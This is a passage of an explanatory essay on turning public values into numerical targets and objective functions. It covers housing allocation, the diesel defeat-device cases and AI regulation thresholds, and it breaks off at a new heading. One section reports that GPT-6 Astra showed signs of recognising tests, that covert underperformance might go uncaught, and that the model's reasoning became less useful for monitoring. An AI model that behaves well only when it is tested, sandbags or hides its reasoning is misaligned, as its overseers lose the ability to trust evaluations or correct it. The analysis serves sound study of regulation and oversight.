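# Turning public values into a mathematical objective: the limits of performance-based regulation and numerical targets

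## What it means to give a government goal a mathematical form

Giving a government goal a mathematical form means replacing a general aim, such as safety or fair treatment, with measurable quantities and, in the most demanding case, with a formula that a computer can maximise. Governments measured their goals long before they had computers. They have set waiting-time targets for hospitals and exam targets for schools, and some regulations are performance standards, which set the required result and let the regulated party choose the method. An automated decision system, software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person, firm or place, often needs the formula as well. Its designers must then specify mathematically both the goal and how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another.

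Governments are adopting such technology quickly. Reported uses of artificial intelligence at 11 US federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not only systems that decide cases.

### A housing office with too few homes

Newham, a borough in east London, had far more applicants for public housing than homes to let. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reviewed its method of choosing among them in *R (on the application of Ahmad) v London Borough of Newham* (2009). The Housing Act 1996, as it then stood, required every local authority to have an allocation scheme that gave "reasonable preference" to certain groups, including homeless people, people in insanitary or overcrowded housing, and people who needed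 to move on medical or welfare grounds. Parliament did not specify how much preference was reasonable or how to rank two households that both qualified.

The aim behind those words is decent housing for those who need it. This is a public value, something a government ought to secure for people, before anyone has defined how to measure it. A housing office cannot measure need directly, but it can use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value, such as the number of people per room or of medical conditions. Newham gave points to a small group of households with several serious needs at once, based on how many members had to move because of overcrowding, environmental health action or illness. Households with two or three points received one offer of a home, and those with four or more received further offers. For most other lettings, the council chose the qualifying bidder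 who had waited longest. Waiting time measures a different value, taking turns, and as Lord Scott observed, it has nothing to do with relative need.

The choice of proxy can change who gets housing. In Santa Clara County, California, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool combines records from seven county agencies to forecast which homeless people's use of public services will cost the most over the coming year, so that they can have priority for permanent housing. High cost may well go with high need, but Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, point out that the tool could pass over young people who cost little now and may suffer more later. It could also disadvantage women, immigrants and minorities if their costs are lower for reasons unrelated to need.

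A target is a level of a measure that a person, firm or public body has orders to reach. Had ministers told Newham to cut the number of overcrowded households on its list by a fifth within two years, that would have been a target. An objective function is a formula that gives every possible outcome a number, which a system then tries to make as large or as small as it can. The simplest version is a weighted sum. Suppose an office judges each plan for letting its homes by two measured outcomes: *P*, the number of people who leave overcrowded or medically unsuitable housing, and *Y*, the total years that the rehoused households had spent on the list. The score of a plan is then

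*S* = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*Y*

and the software picks the plan with the highest *S*. The numbers *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights. A weight states how much of one value is worth giving up for a unit of another, so only the ratio between the two matters, and doubling both leaves every ranking as it was.

In a simple case, two applicants want the same vacant home. A family of four in an overcrowded flat has waited two years, and a single man who needs to move on medical grounds has waited nine. If *w*₁, the weight on household size, is 1 and *w*₂ is the weight on years waited, the family scores 4 + 2*w*₂ and the man scores 1 + 9*w*₂. They tie when *w*₂ is 3/7, or about 0.43. The family gets the home if *w*₂ is 0.4, by 4.8 to 4.6, and the man gets it if *w*₂ is 0.5, by 5.5 to 5. Whoever sets *w*₂ therefore decides which of them is housed, perhaps years before either applies.

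A weighted sum also fixes the exchange rate between factors. The tenth year of waiting adds as much to the score as the first, and a fifth person in a crowded flat adds as much as the second. More elaborate formulas avoid this, but then someone has to choose how the score changes with each factor, as well as the weights.

Some requirements cannot be traded off against others. In its main scheme, Newham let no more than 5 per cent of homes to existing tenants who wanted a transfer but had no priority need. In an optimising system, that cap would be a constraint, a condition that every acceptable decision must meet. A plan that gave 6 per cent of homes to such tenants would be rejected, whatever its *S*. Setting the cap at 5 per cent is also a value judgement, and Baroness Hale treated it as a balance that the council was entitled to strike.

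Two lower courts had held Newham's scheme unlawful, chiefly because it ranked most priority applicants by waiting time instead of need, but the House of Lords disagreed. Hale reasoned that a court that gives more weight to one factor necessarily gives less to the others, as in a weighted sum, and that it does so after hearing from only a few applicants. Lord Neuberger accepted that ranking by waiting time was rough and ready, but upheld it partly because it was clear, simple to run and transparent.

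### Targets for people and objectives for software

A target for people and an objective for software are both numbers that represent a goal, but they omit different things. The target names one measure and the level to reach. Exceeding that level earns no credit, and the manager must work out how to handle the office's other responsibilities. Managers can do this because they know much about the target's purpose, but they can also resent the target. Levy and colleagues recount how modellers studying fire station closures in New York used response time as a proxy for success, since deaths and property damage were relatively rare and depended partly on things outside the department's control. Lieutenants received stopwatches to record the times, and firefighters who disliked the exercise fudged the data.

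An optimiser will not falsify data out of resentment, as a person might, but it takes account only of what its designers put into the formula and the constraints. Any outcome they leave out has, in effect, a weight of zero. If *P* does not count people in damp flats, a plan that leaves all of them there scores no worse for it. Goodhart's law applies whether people or machines pursue a measure, and says that the measure tends to lose its link with the value it stands for once it is pursued.

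Much government software has no objective function. A program that sorts Newham's applicants by registration date follows a rule, without anyone having to weigh one goal against another. The difficulty arises with systems that search for the best plan and with machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in past data. *Deploying Machine Learning for a Sustainable Future* (Coglianese 2020) explains that in machine learning, people choose what the algorithm should predict, and the algorithm selects the variables and the form of the model.

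### The precondition of goal clarity and precision

In *Assessing Automated Administration*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) list four preconditions for handing an official task to machine learning. An agency needs adequate money and staff, a large quantity of relevant data, data that fit the population in question, and what they call goal clarity and precision. A learning algorithm has to optimise a mathematically defined objective, and in their words, "Vague goals, such as fairness or reasonableness, cannot meet the mathematical precision needed." Someone must define fairness, for instance as favourable outcomes in proportion to each racial group's share of the applicants. Any trade-off between values must also be specified precisely, and Coglianese and Lai add that an agency will need sufficient direction from statute and input from society to do this.

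Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* considers a benefits agency deciding who is eligible. If the agency wants only accurate decisions, its objective is to minimise forecasting error. If it also wants to minimise unfairness to applicants from a racial minority, it must choose how to measure unfairness. It could compare each group's share of awards with its share of the population or of applicants, or it could compare how often it wrongly refuses eligible people in each group. The agency must then decide how much weight to give fairness, because greater fairness will almost surely reduce accuracy. One way to write the combined goal is to minimise *E* + *λU*, where *E* is the forecasting error, *U* is the chosen measure of unfairness and *λ* is the weight on it. The agency would ignore fairness if it set *λ* to zero, and would give up almost any amount of accuracy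 for fairness if it made *λ* very large. Few statutes would help an agency choose a value in between. Environmental officials face the same problem with safety because, as Coglianese notes, the question of how safe is "safe enough" has only a loose answer.

Coglianese and Lai say that an agency need not meet any of the four preconditions perfectly, but should not consider automation where it fails to meet them even minimally. That allowance needs some interpretation when applied to the requirement for a mathematically precise goal, since any programmer can make a goal precise by typing in a value for *λ*. The matters of degree are how well the formula matches the public value and how far the people with authority over the matter have accepted it. Coglianese sees the difficulty in acceptance, because the goal must be acceptable as policy as well as capable of mathematical definition.

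Choosing a plausible figure without examining it further is riskier than it may look. Levy and colleagues describe research on subsidies meant to keep a sudden loss of income from ruining a household. Even with the same policy aim and instrument, slightly different and equally plausible ways of stating the problem mathematically could completely reverse the order in which households should receive help.

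Precision also has advantages. In US constitutional law, Congress may give lawmaking power to an agency only if it also supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has accepted phrases as loose as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Coglianese and Lai argue that an algorithm's objective would be far more intelligible than that, and could make administration more accountable. Levy and colleagues see a benefit in formalisation when the public can inspect the formula, because critics then have something definite to contest. Both arguments depend on the public being able to see the formula and on a public body, rather than a software supplier, choosing it.

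### Why an official can act on a vague statute

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, spells out what counts as compliance. A standard calls for judgement, usually including judgement about purpose. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a shop's duty to clean up a spill within a reasonable time. "Reasonable preference" in the Housing Act was a standard, and Parliament put no number on it. Several councils applied it through points systems, and Newham ran one based on need until 2002. But Newham's later scheme also let housing officers give priority in special cases that its normal rules did not cover, where they had to rely on judgement.

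Judgement of this kind can work without a formula because an official only has to decide the cases that arise. An officer who gives the vacant home to the family of four has acted as though *w*₂ were below 3/7, but she does not have to know this or say what she would have done had the single man waited twelve years. Officials do not have to share a reason either. One member of a panel may favour the family for the sake of the children's health and another because the flat is the right size, and they can still agree to give the family the home. Coglianese calls these "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. An optimiser needs the exchange rate in advance because it has to compare every plan open to it, including plans that no one on the panel would have discussed.

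Discretion also lets officials balance aims that the law has not reconciled. Homelessness services in the United States generally give priority to the most vulnerable households. But *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes chose less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from intensive help.

Courts require officials to base their decisions on more than instinct. To set a limit on ozone pollution, US officials must review the health evidence, consider alternative limits and give reasons for their choice, according to The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. Discretion still makes decisions less consistent. Coglianese and Lai point to disability benefits, where results differ markedly from one official to another.

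Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate the contrast because they accept vague instructions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that these models understand words through their public use, and might help legal theory make progress with terms such as "justice". Pokharel and colleagues tested two small models on something close to the housing officer's task. They gave the models questionnaire answers from households seeking help in St. Louis and asked, pair by pair, which household should get the scarcer and more intensive kind of housing, without providing a scoring formula. They combined each model's choices into a ranking, then repeated the procedure. Agreement between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

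Those models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the results are poor evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026. But a more consistent model would still have the underlying problem. A follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), notes that its consistency tests cannot detect a judge who is biased in a perfectly consistent way. A model that ranked households identically every time would still trade need against waiting time at some rate, and no council would have chosen that rate or be able to look it up. In this respect, the model is more like an official with discretion than an optimiser with a published objective.

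Governments have much longer experience with targets than with objective functions. How much of that experience carries over depends on whether governing by targets is like optimising a fixed objective. If it is, the record of targets should help explain why proxies diverge from the values they stand for. Even with perfect proxies, someone would still have to set the weights, which raises the question of whether governments, whose citizens disagree about what matters most, can agree on exact trade-offs at all.

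## How performance-based regulation works and where it fails

Performance standards are legally binding targets, and a firm that misses one may lose the right to sell its product. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) traces the idea back at least to the Code of Hammurabi. Modern governments apply it to engines, medicine bottles, buildings and much else. Their experience is some of the best evidence on what happens when a government sets a numerical target for a public value and lets others decide how to meet it.

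### Rules about methods and rules about results

A regulator who wants safer factories can prescribe a method, such as installing a particular type of valve, or set a performance standard. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a report from the US National Academies, also distinguishes rules that address one contributor to a problem from rules that address the problem as a whole.

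Combining the two distinctions gives four types of rule. The order to install a valve prescribes a method for dealing with one contributor to a problem. A limit on sulphur dioxide prescribes a result for one contributor, which is what people usually mean by a performance standard. An employer's duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards prescribes a result for the whole problem. The remaining type, management-based regulation, requires a firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them. Some professionals call this type "performance-based" too, which makes it hard to compare claims about how well performance standards work.

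Performance standards also differ from one another. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) classifies them by six features and warns policymakers not to assume that one standard will work the way another did. Most of the examples below come from the 2002 report by Coglianese and colleagues, which summarised a workshop of regulators and researchers.

| Feature | At one end | At the other end |
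|---|---|---|
| Precision of the required result | Plants beside a railway must not become a fire hazard | Plants must stay at least three feet from the track |
| Distance from the goal | The water quality of a river | The discharge from one source |
| Way of determining performance | Measurement, as with a monitor in a smokestack | Prediction, as with a computer simulation of a nuclear plant |
| Basis for the level | The risk that the regulator considers acceptable | What known technology can achieve |
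| Unit that must comply | Each product or firm | An average, such as the fuel economy of a carmaker's whole fleet |
| Burden of proof | The regulator must show a breach | The firm must show that it complies |

A regulator can rarely set a standard that is both easy to enforce and close to what the public wants. An inspector can check the discharge from one source fairly easily, but a river could stay dirty even if every source complied. A standard for the river's water quality is closer to the public's goal, but when the river fails to meet it, the inspector must work out which sources are responsible.

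### Why governments prefer to set results

The usual argument for performance standards is economic. A firm generally knows its own equipment and costs better than its regulator does, so it can find a cheaper way to reach the required result. A performance standard also gives the firm a reason to look for new methods. Under a rule that requires a particular technology, a firm that finds a better one can't use it to comply until the regulator grants a waiver or changes the rule.

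Several US presidents have accepted the argument. Since the early 1990s, a presidential order has directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives instead of methods wherever feasible, and President Obama repeated the instruction in 2011. Coglianese and the environmental economist Lori Bennear describe these orders in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review.

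The savings can be larger when the required result applies to a group of firms as a whole. Suppose factory A can cut pollution for $100 a ton and factory B for $500 a ton. If each must cut ten tons, the total cost is $6,000. If A makes all twenty tons of cuts, the cost is $2,000, and the public is no worse off if it does not matter which factory the pollution comes from. A tax on each ton, or a system of permits that firms can trade, would shift the cuts towards A without the regulator knowing either factory's costs. Bennear and Coglianese count both the tax and the permits as performance standards, because what a firm pays depends on how much it pollutes, whatever method it uses to cut pollution.

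A performance standard is supposed to let firms choose how to comply, but sometimes only one method is feasible. The White House budget office has called it misleading to describe a rule as a performance standard in that case. Small firms may not want the choice even when they have it. Finding a method costs money, and Coglianese and colleagues report that some firms would prefer to be told what to do. Trade associations and governments publish codes of practice to help small firms, but these codes usually prescribe methods, a practice that performance standards were supposed to replace.

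### Five steps from a value to a penalty

To regulate by results, an agency has to choose an outcome, define a test, set a level, monitor firms and punish those that fail. *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc* (2002), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this for heavy-truck engines in the 1990s.

The public value was clean air. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and to airborne particles that harm health, so the chosen outcome was the mass of these gases an engine emitted per unit of work. The test ran a representative engine in a laboratory. The level was 4.0 grams per brake horsepower-hour, the work an engine does in an hour at one horsepower. For monitoring, EPA relied heavily on the manufacturers, who submitted test data for every engine family and model year and had to disclose any device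 that changed an engine's emissions in real driving. The main sanction was to withhold the certificate a manufacturer needed to sell the engine.

Each step narrowed the aim, from clean air to limiting nitrogen oxides from trucks, and then to limiting nitrogen oxides from one engine in a laboratory. EPA knew that emissions on the road might differ from those in the laboratory, so its regulations banned "defeat devices", which make pollution controls less effective in normal use. That ban restricts how manufacturers can meet the emissions limit, so even this standard was not purely performance-based.

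In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese lists four ways performance-based rules go wrong: conflict, fraud and gaming, "teaching to the test", and tunnel vision.

### Conflict

Coglianese doubts that performance standards will reduce quarrels between government and industry. Some advocates expect them to, because a firm that can choose its method has less to complain about, but businesses and environmental groups have both continued to sue over the many performance standards EPA has issued for emissions.

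Letting truck engine manufacturers choose how to meet an emissions limit did not resolve who should pay for clean air, or by when. In settling an earlier case, the manufacturers had agreed to meet a limit of 2.5 grams by October 2002, fifteen months before it would otherwise have applied. Two of them, Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel, later asked the court for more time, pointing out that EPA had once estimated the cost of the new limit at $300 to $800 an engine but now estimated it at $8,943. EPA replied that the lower estimate assumed an engine that already met the 4.0-gram limit, whereas the manufacturers' engines emitted 6.0 grams. Cummins, a competitor that had spent heavily to meet the deadline, urged the court not to move it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the extension.

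### Truck engines that passed the test

The 6.0-gram engines had all passed a 4.0-gram test. That test averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, or turning force, according to Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in The Regulatory Review. It simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. It did not cover the faster, steady speeds common on highways, where EPA found that nitrogen oxide emissions were worst, as Transport Topics reported in *EPA Fines Engine Makers*.

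EPA alleged that from 1987 to 1998 the manufacturers sold engines whose software changed the timing of fuel injection on the highway, which saved fuel but raised emissions of nitrogen oxides to two or three times the limit. The timing did not change in the laboratory, so the test did not reveal this. The manufacturers had an incentive to save fuel at the expense of emissions because truck owners pay for their fuel, while other people breathe most of the smog. According to the court's opinion, EPA estimated that bringing a 6.0-gram engine down to 2.5 grams would increase its fuel consumption by 2.5 per cent, at a cost of $3,620 over the engine's life.

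The EPA counted 1.3 million such engines from seven manufacturers. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* summarises their longer history of the episode, *The Law of the Test*. It puts the excess nitrogen oxide emissions at more than a million tons, and cites one estimate that this roughly equalled the emissions from 65 million additional cars a year. The pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

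The manufacturers never admitted liability. They argued that the regulations had not clearly prohibited their timing strategies, and some complained that EPA had known about the limits of its test, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*. This defence shows how hard it can be to distinguish fraud from what Coglianese calls teaching to the test, where a firm meets the letter of a standard in whatever way suits it best, at the expense of the standard's purpose. He sees nothing intrinsically wrong with firms keeping down the cost of compliance. But the standard is only a constraint, and the firm's objective is still profit, so the standard gives the firm no reason to avoid harms the test does not measure.

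In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to pay about $83 million in penalties, then the largest sum EPA had collected in an enforcement case. EPA estimated their total spending under the settlement at more than $1 billion. They could still sell the old engines until October 2002, because they said that removing the defeat devices at once would make the engines unmarketable. The firms had 95 per cent of the US market for heavy diesel engines, according to the environmental news service edie, so EPA could not easily use its strongest sanction. Withholding their certificates would have halted most of the country's production.

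The settlement also required manufacturers to pass a second laboratory test at steady speeds and to stay below "not-to-exceed" limits in real-world conditions, according to the official notice on govinfo. Unlike an average, a not-to-exceed limit does not let good results in one condition offset bad results in another.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen did the same with cars, and this time the manufacturer admitted it. Its software turned pollution controls on during the official test and off afterwards. The test took place on a dynamometer, which the campaign group PEER describes as "essentially a big treadmill". On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, Coglianese and Nash report, and the deception went on for nearly seven years. As a result, the chief executive lost his job and the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

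The discovery began with studies suggesting that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and that the gap was wider in Europe than in the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental group, wanted to learn how manufacturers had met the stricter American limits so that European buyers could get the same improvements. It commissioned West Virginia University to test the exhaust of diesel cars in the United States, according to Magzter's *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*.

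Coglianese and Nash think that EPA could readily have anticipated the fraud after its experience with trucks. Chris Grundler, who ran EPA's transportation office, said in 2015 that the agency had focused its road tests on heavy trucks because they produced the emissions. Diesel passenger vehicles accounted for far less than 1 per cent of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants from vehicles. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, but it left a class of vehicles that had to do little more than pass the laboratory test. The earlier penalties did not end the problem among truck engine manufacturers either. Cummins, one of the firms that settled in 1998, later agreed to another settlement, valued at more than $2 billion, over software that made pollution controls less effective in normal driving, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

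### Tunnel vision: medicine bottles, air bags and leaking houses

Coglianese uses the term "tunnel vision" for a standard that covers one value and lets firms sacrifice others to reach it. His main example is child-resistant packaging. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 is meant to keep children under five from poisoning themselves with medicines and household chemicals. The regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, forbid the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to prescribe package designs, so it has to regulate by results. Manufacturers test a package on panels of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, according to CHPA (2025), a trade association. Under the pass levels in CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85 per cent of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 per cent must still have failed by the end of the test.

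The early containers kept children out, but many adults also struggled to open them. Some adults who finally got into an aspirin bottle left it open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A closure could therefore do well in the test yet leave a child at home less safe than an ordinary cap would have. According to Coglianese, regulators at first required only child resistance and took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the package.

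The legal texts suggest a narrower mistake than forgetting adults. The Act's definition of special packaging, which CHPA reproduces, includes the words "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". An adult test also existed before the 1995 reform, but it used adults who were less likely to struggle with the closures. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced that panel with 100 people aged 50 to 70, and the commission's announcement described the people they replaced as "younger adults".

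The first US air bag standard relied on crash tests with dummies the size of an average adult man, Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review. Air bags that met the standard created additional risks for children and smaller adults, and the government later developed a more sophisticated test for "smart" air bags. No one had decided that children's safety mattered less, but the original test used a man-sized dummy to represent every occupant, and manufacturers designed air bags to protect an occupant of that size.

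Performance standards can omit an entire property that matters. New Zealand's building standards required durability and stability but not weatherproofing, so builders could comply using cheaper materials that let in rain. Coglianese reports up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings. Bennear and Coglianese take this explanation from a single study, so other causes may have contributed. If the explanation is right, the standards failed even though builders did not need to deceive inspectors.

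### The same steps in rules for AI

A regulator of AI faces the same five steps and has trouble with the first two, because words such as "fair" and "safe" are as hard to turn into a test as into an objective function. Coglianese writes in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, that performance standards may suit AI inside a larger product that an agency can test, such as a vehicle, but expects that regulators will often be unable to devise clear tests for algorithms themselves.

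Some AI rules use a quantity that is easier to measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. American rules have usually set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models uses the same figure.

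These thresholds determine which developers have additional duties. They are not performance standards, because a developer may exceed them. Training compute suits this kind of threshold in some ways, since a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it measures what went into a model, while the public cares about what the model can do. Improved training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, observed that smaller models could predict toxic chemicals just as well as the large language models then causing alarm. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary developers may therefore miss a small, dangerous system and still cover a large, harmless one.

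*The governance misspecification problem* calls this failure "governance misspecification". It occurs when a legal rule does not serve its purpose because it relies on a poor proxy term or measure. The rule may cover too little or too much. In 1992, the US Congress regulated home copying of digital music on the assumption that digital tape recorders would become common. Its definition of a digital recording excluded music stored on computer drives. When the first portable MP3 players arrived, a court held that the law did not apply to one of them, and the law was obsolete less than six years after its enactment. The law failed because the technology had changed, without anyone having to cheat.

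Some imprecision is worth accepting. A speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but as the same article notes, it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. The EU's threshold is also partly protected against becoming outdated, because a developer can try to show that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing one or change the threshold itself.

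A threshold can instead be based on tests of what a model can do, as in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that the company strengthened its protections in response. Such a threshold tracks the danger more directly than training compute does, but it depends on the test predicting how the model will behave elsewhere.

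That is now in doubt for some tests, because models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. Transformer reported Apollo's conclusion that a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues the aims its developers intend), because the model had higher rates of test awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs of test awareness.

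Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes a fifth of the time. An inspector who starts out 50 per cent confident that a model is safe would be 83 per cent confident after it passes. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises nine tests in ten, behaves well in all of those, and still passes a fifth of the rest. It would pass 92 per cent of the time, and a pass would raise the inspector's confidence to only 52 per cent. If it passed every time, as an engine can be programmed to do, a pass would leave the inspector's confidence unchanged.

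The evidence does not establish that GPT-6 Astra behaves worse when it believes no one is testing it. The Volkswagen case also differs in intent, because engineers wrote the defeat software, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone having wanted it to. Fines can deter a firm from cheating, but they have less effect on behaviour the firm did not choose and may not be able to detect. Transformer quoted OpenAI's acknowledgement that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". For trucks, part of the remedy was to set limits for real driving. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, but Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become much less useful for this.

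Firms may also game the rules. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (Tlaie, 2024) suggests that developers might focus on meeting the AI Act's compliance requirements instead of making their systems safe. Its examples are imagined scenarios, so they show that this could happen but not how often it does.

### Whether other kinds of rule do better

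Defenders of performance standards can fairly reply that people game every kind of rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a prohibition with no performance test, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so it was never "in orbit" under the treaty's wording. Rules that prescribe methods can also fail, because a factory can install the required valve and still have accidents. The Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre, argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules that prescribe a design.

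Coglianese concedes that conflict, gaming and tunnel vision can arise under any type of regulation. But he argues that performance standards may make some of these problems more likely, because they focus attention on a highly specific goal and let firms choose how to reach it. The diesel cases support part of this argument. A rule that specified an injection timing for all conditions would have left the manufacturers less room to argue about what the law allowed. It might also have slowed the development of cleaner engines, and we cannot tell from the history of the scandals how much improvement in air quality would have been lost as a result.

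Scandals show how performance standards fail but not how often, because journalists and courts do not investigate standards that work. A proper comparison would examine performance standards and prescribed methods applied to the same problem. Participants in the 2002 workshop agreed that few such studies existed, although several thought performance standards preferable in the vast majority of situations. Bennear and Coglianese, writing after Obama's 2011 order, knew of no systematic comparison between uniform performance standards and prescribed methods in the same setting. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, still reported a "paucity" of evidence.

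More research exists on pollution taxes and tradable permits, and it generally confirms that they achieve results at lower cost than uniform performance standards. But this research compares one kind of performance standard with another. Other studies compare a rule's results with its forecast. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) replaced EPA's assumptions about its 2007 truck limits with what had happened by 2022, and found that the agency had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. This does not show whether a different kind of rule would have done better.

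Regulators mix the types. Coglianese's 2019 presentation covers case studies of pipelines in the United States and Canada and of offshore oil and gas in US waters and the North Sea. All the regulators used every type of rule, including prescribed methods. US rail regulators require passenger cars to meet a performance standard for surviving crashes and also prescribe how to inspect trains. Some rules prescribe a technology but let a firm use another if the firm can show an equivalent result. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that prescribed designs may be better where a failure would be very serious and existing technology works well.

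## Why governing by target resembles optimising a fixed objective

A regulator who sets an emissions limit and a designer who writes an objective function have much the same task. Each defines success in advance and relies on someone or something else to achieve it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who may not do what the principal intended. AI researchers increasingly describe a system with a badly defined objective function in the same terms, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026).

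| Role | Governing by target | Optimising a fixed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Regulator or minister | Designer |
| Who or what pursues it | Firm, hospital or school | Optimiser |
| Form of the goal | Target and its test | Objective function |
| Reason to pursue it | Penalty or bonus | Reward, a score that the algorithm tries to raise |
| What the goal omits | Harms that the test does not cover | Outcomes with a weight of zero |

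### How a reward moves effort

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model that explains the critics' worry in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models usually gave the agent a single task, so a reward only had to make the agent work. When several tasks compete for the agent's time, a reward also affects how the agent divides it.

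Suppose a benefits officer has ten hours to spend on a batch of claims. She spends *s* hours on speed, which her agency measures, and *c* hours on care, which it does not. The value to the public is

*V* = 2√*s* + 2√*c*

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on either task adds less than the hour before, so an even split is best and gives 2√5 + 2√5, or about 8.94. If the agency pays her only for speed and she responds only to pay, she spends all ten hours on speed. The agency's measure of output, 2√*s*, is then 41 per cent higher than under the even split, while the value to the public is 29 per cent lower, at 2√10, or about 6.32.

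Most officers care somewhat about doing the job properly. If an officer values care a fraction *k* as much as speed, she divides her hours between care (*c*) and speed (*s*) so that *c*/*s* = *k*², because at that point another minute on either is worth the same to her.

| How much she values care, relative to speed | Hours on speed | Hours on care | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5 | 5 | 8.94 |
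| Half as much | 8 | 2 | 8.49 |
| A tenth as much | 9.9 | 0.1 | 6.92 |
| Not at all | 10 | 0 | 6.32 |

An officer who gives care only half its proper weight still produces 95 per cent of the possible value. The serious losses come when she gives it almost no weight, as an optimiser normally does when its designers have left care out of the formula.

### When the best reward is none

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay for results. An officer on a fixed salary may then be willing to divide her ten hours however the agency asks, which gives the full 8.94. If she has no preference between the tasks, even a tiny bonus for speed will lead her to spend all her time on speed. The bonus would make up for the loss only if it led her to work twenty hours, since 2√20 is also 8.94.

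Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when an unmeasured task is so important that neglecting it makes the job worthless. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner could offer a bonus for finishing on time, but cannot measure attention to detail or helpful advice, and so may do better to offer no bonus. The economist George Baker reached a related result in 1992. If a measure tracks the agent's real contribution well in some circumstances and badly in others, the agent puts effort into the wrong circumstances, and the employer should weaken the reward.

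A principal who offers only weak rewards can still use other tools, such as restricting what the agent may do. A salesperson on commission can safely have some freedom during working hours because the commission gives her an incentive to return to selling. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage has no such incentive, which may help explain why bureaucracies have so many rules. The EPA used a similar restriction when it banned defeat devices as well as limiting emissions.

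Holmstrom and Milgrom draw their evidence from business. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. The model predicts this difference because a franchisee owns the business and has reason to protect its long-term value, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. The comparison does not show how much effort a public target would divert.

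### A reward function as an incomplete contract

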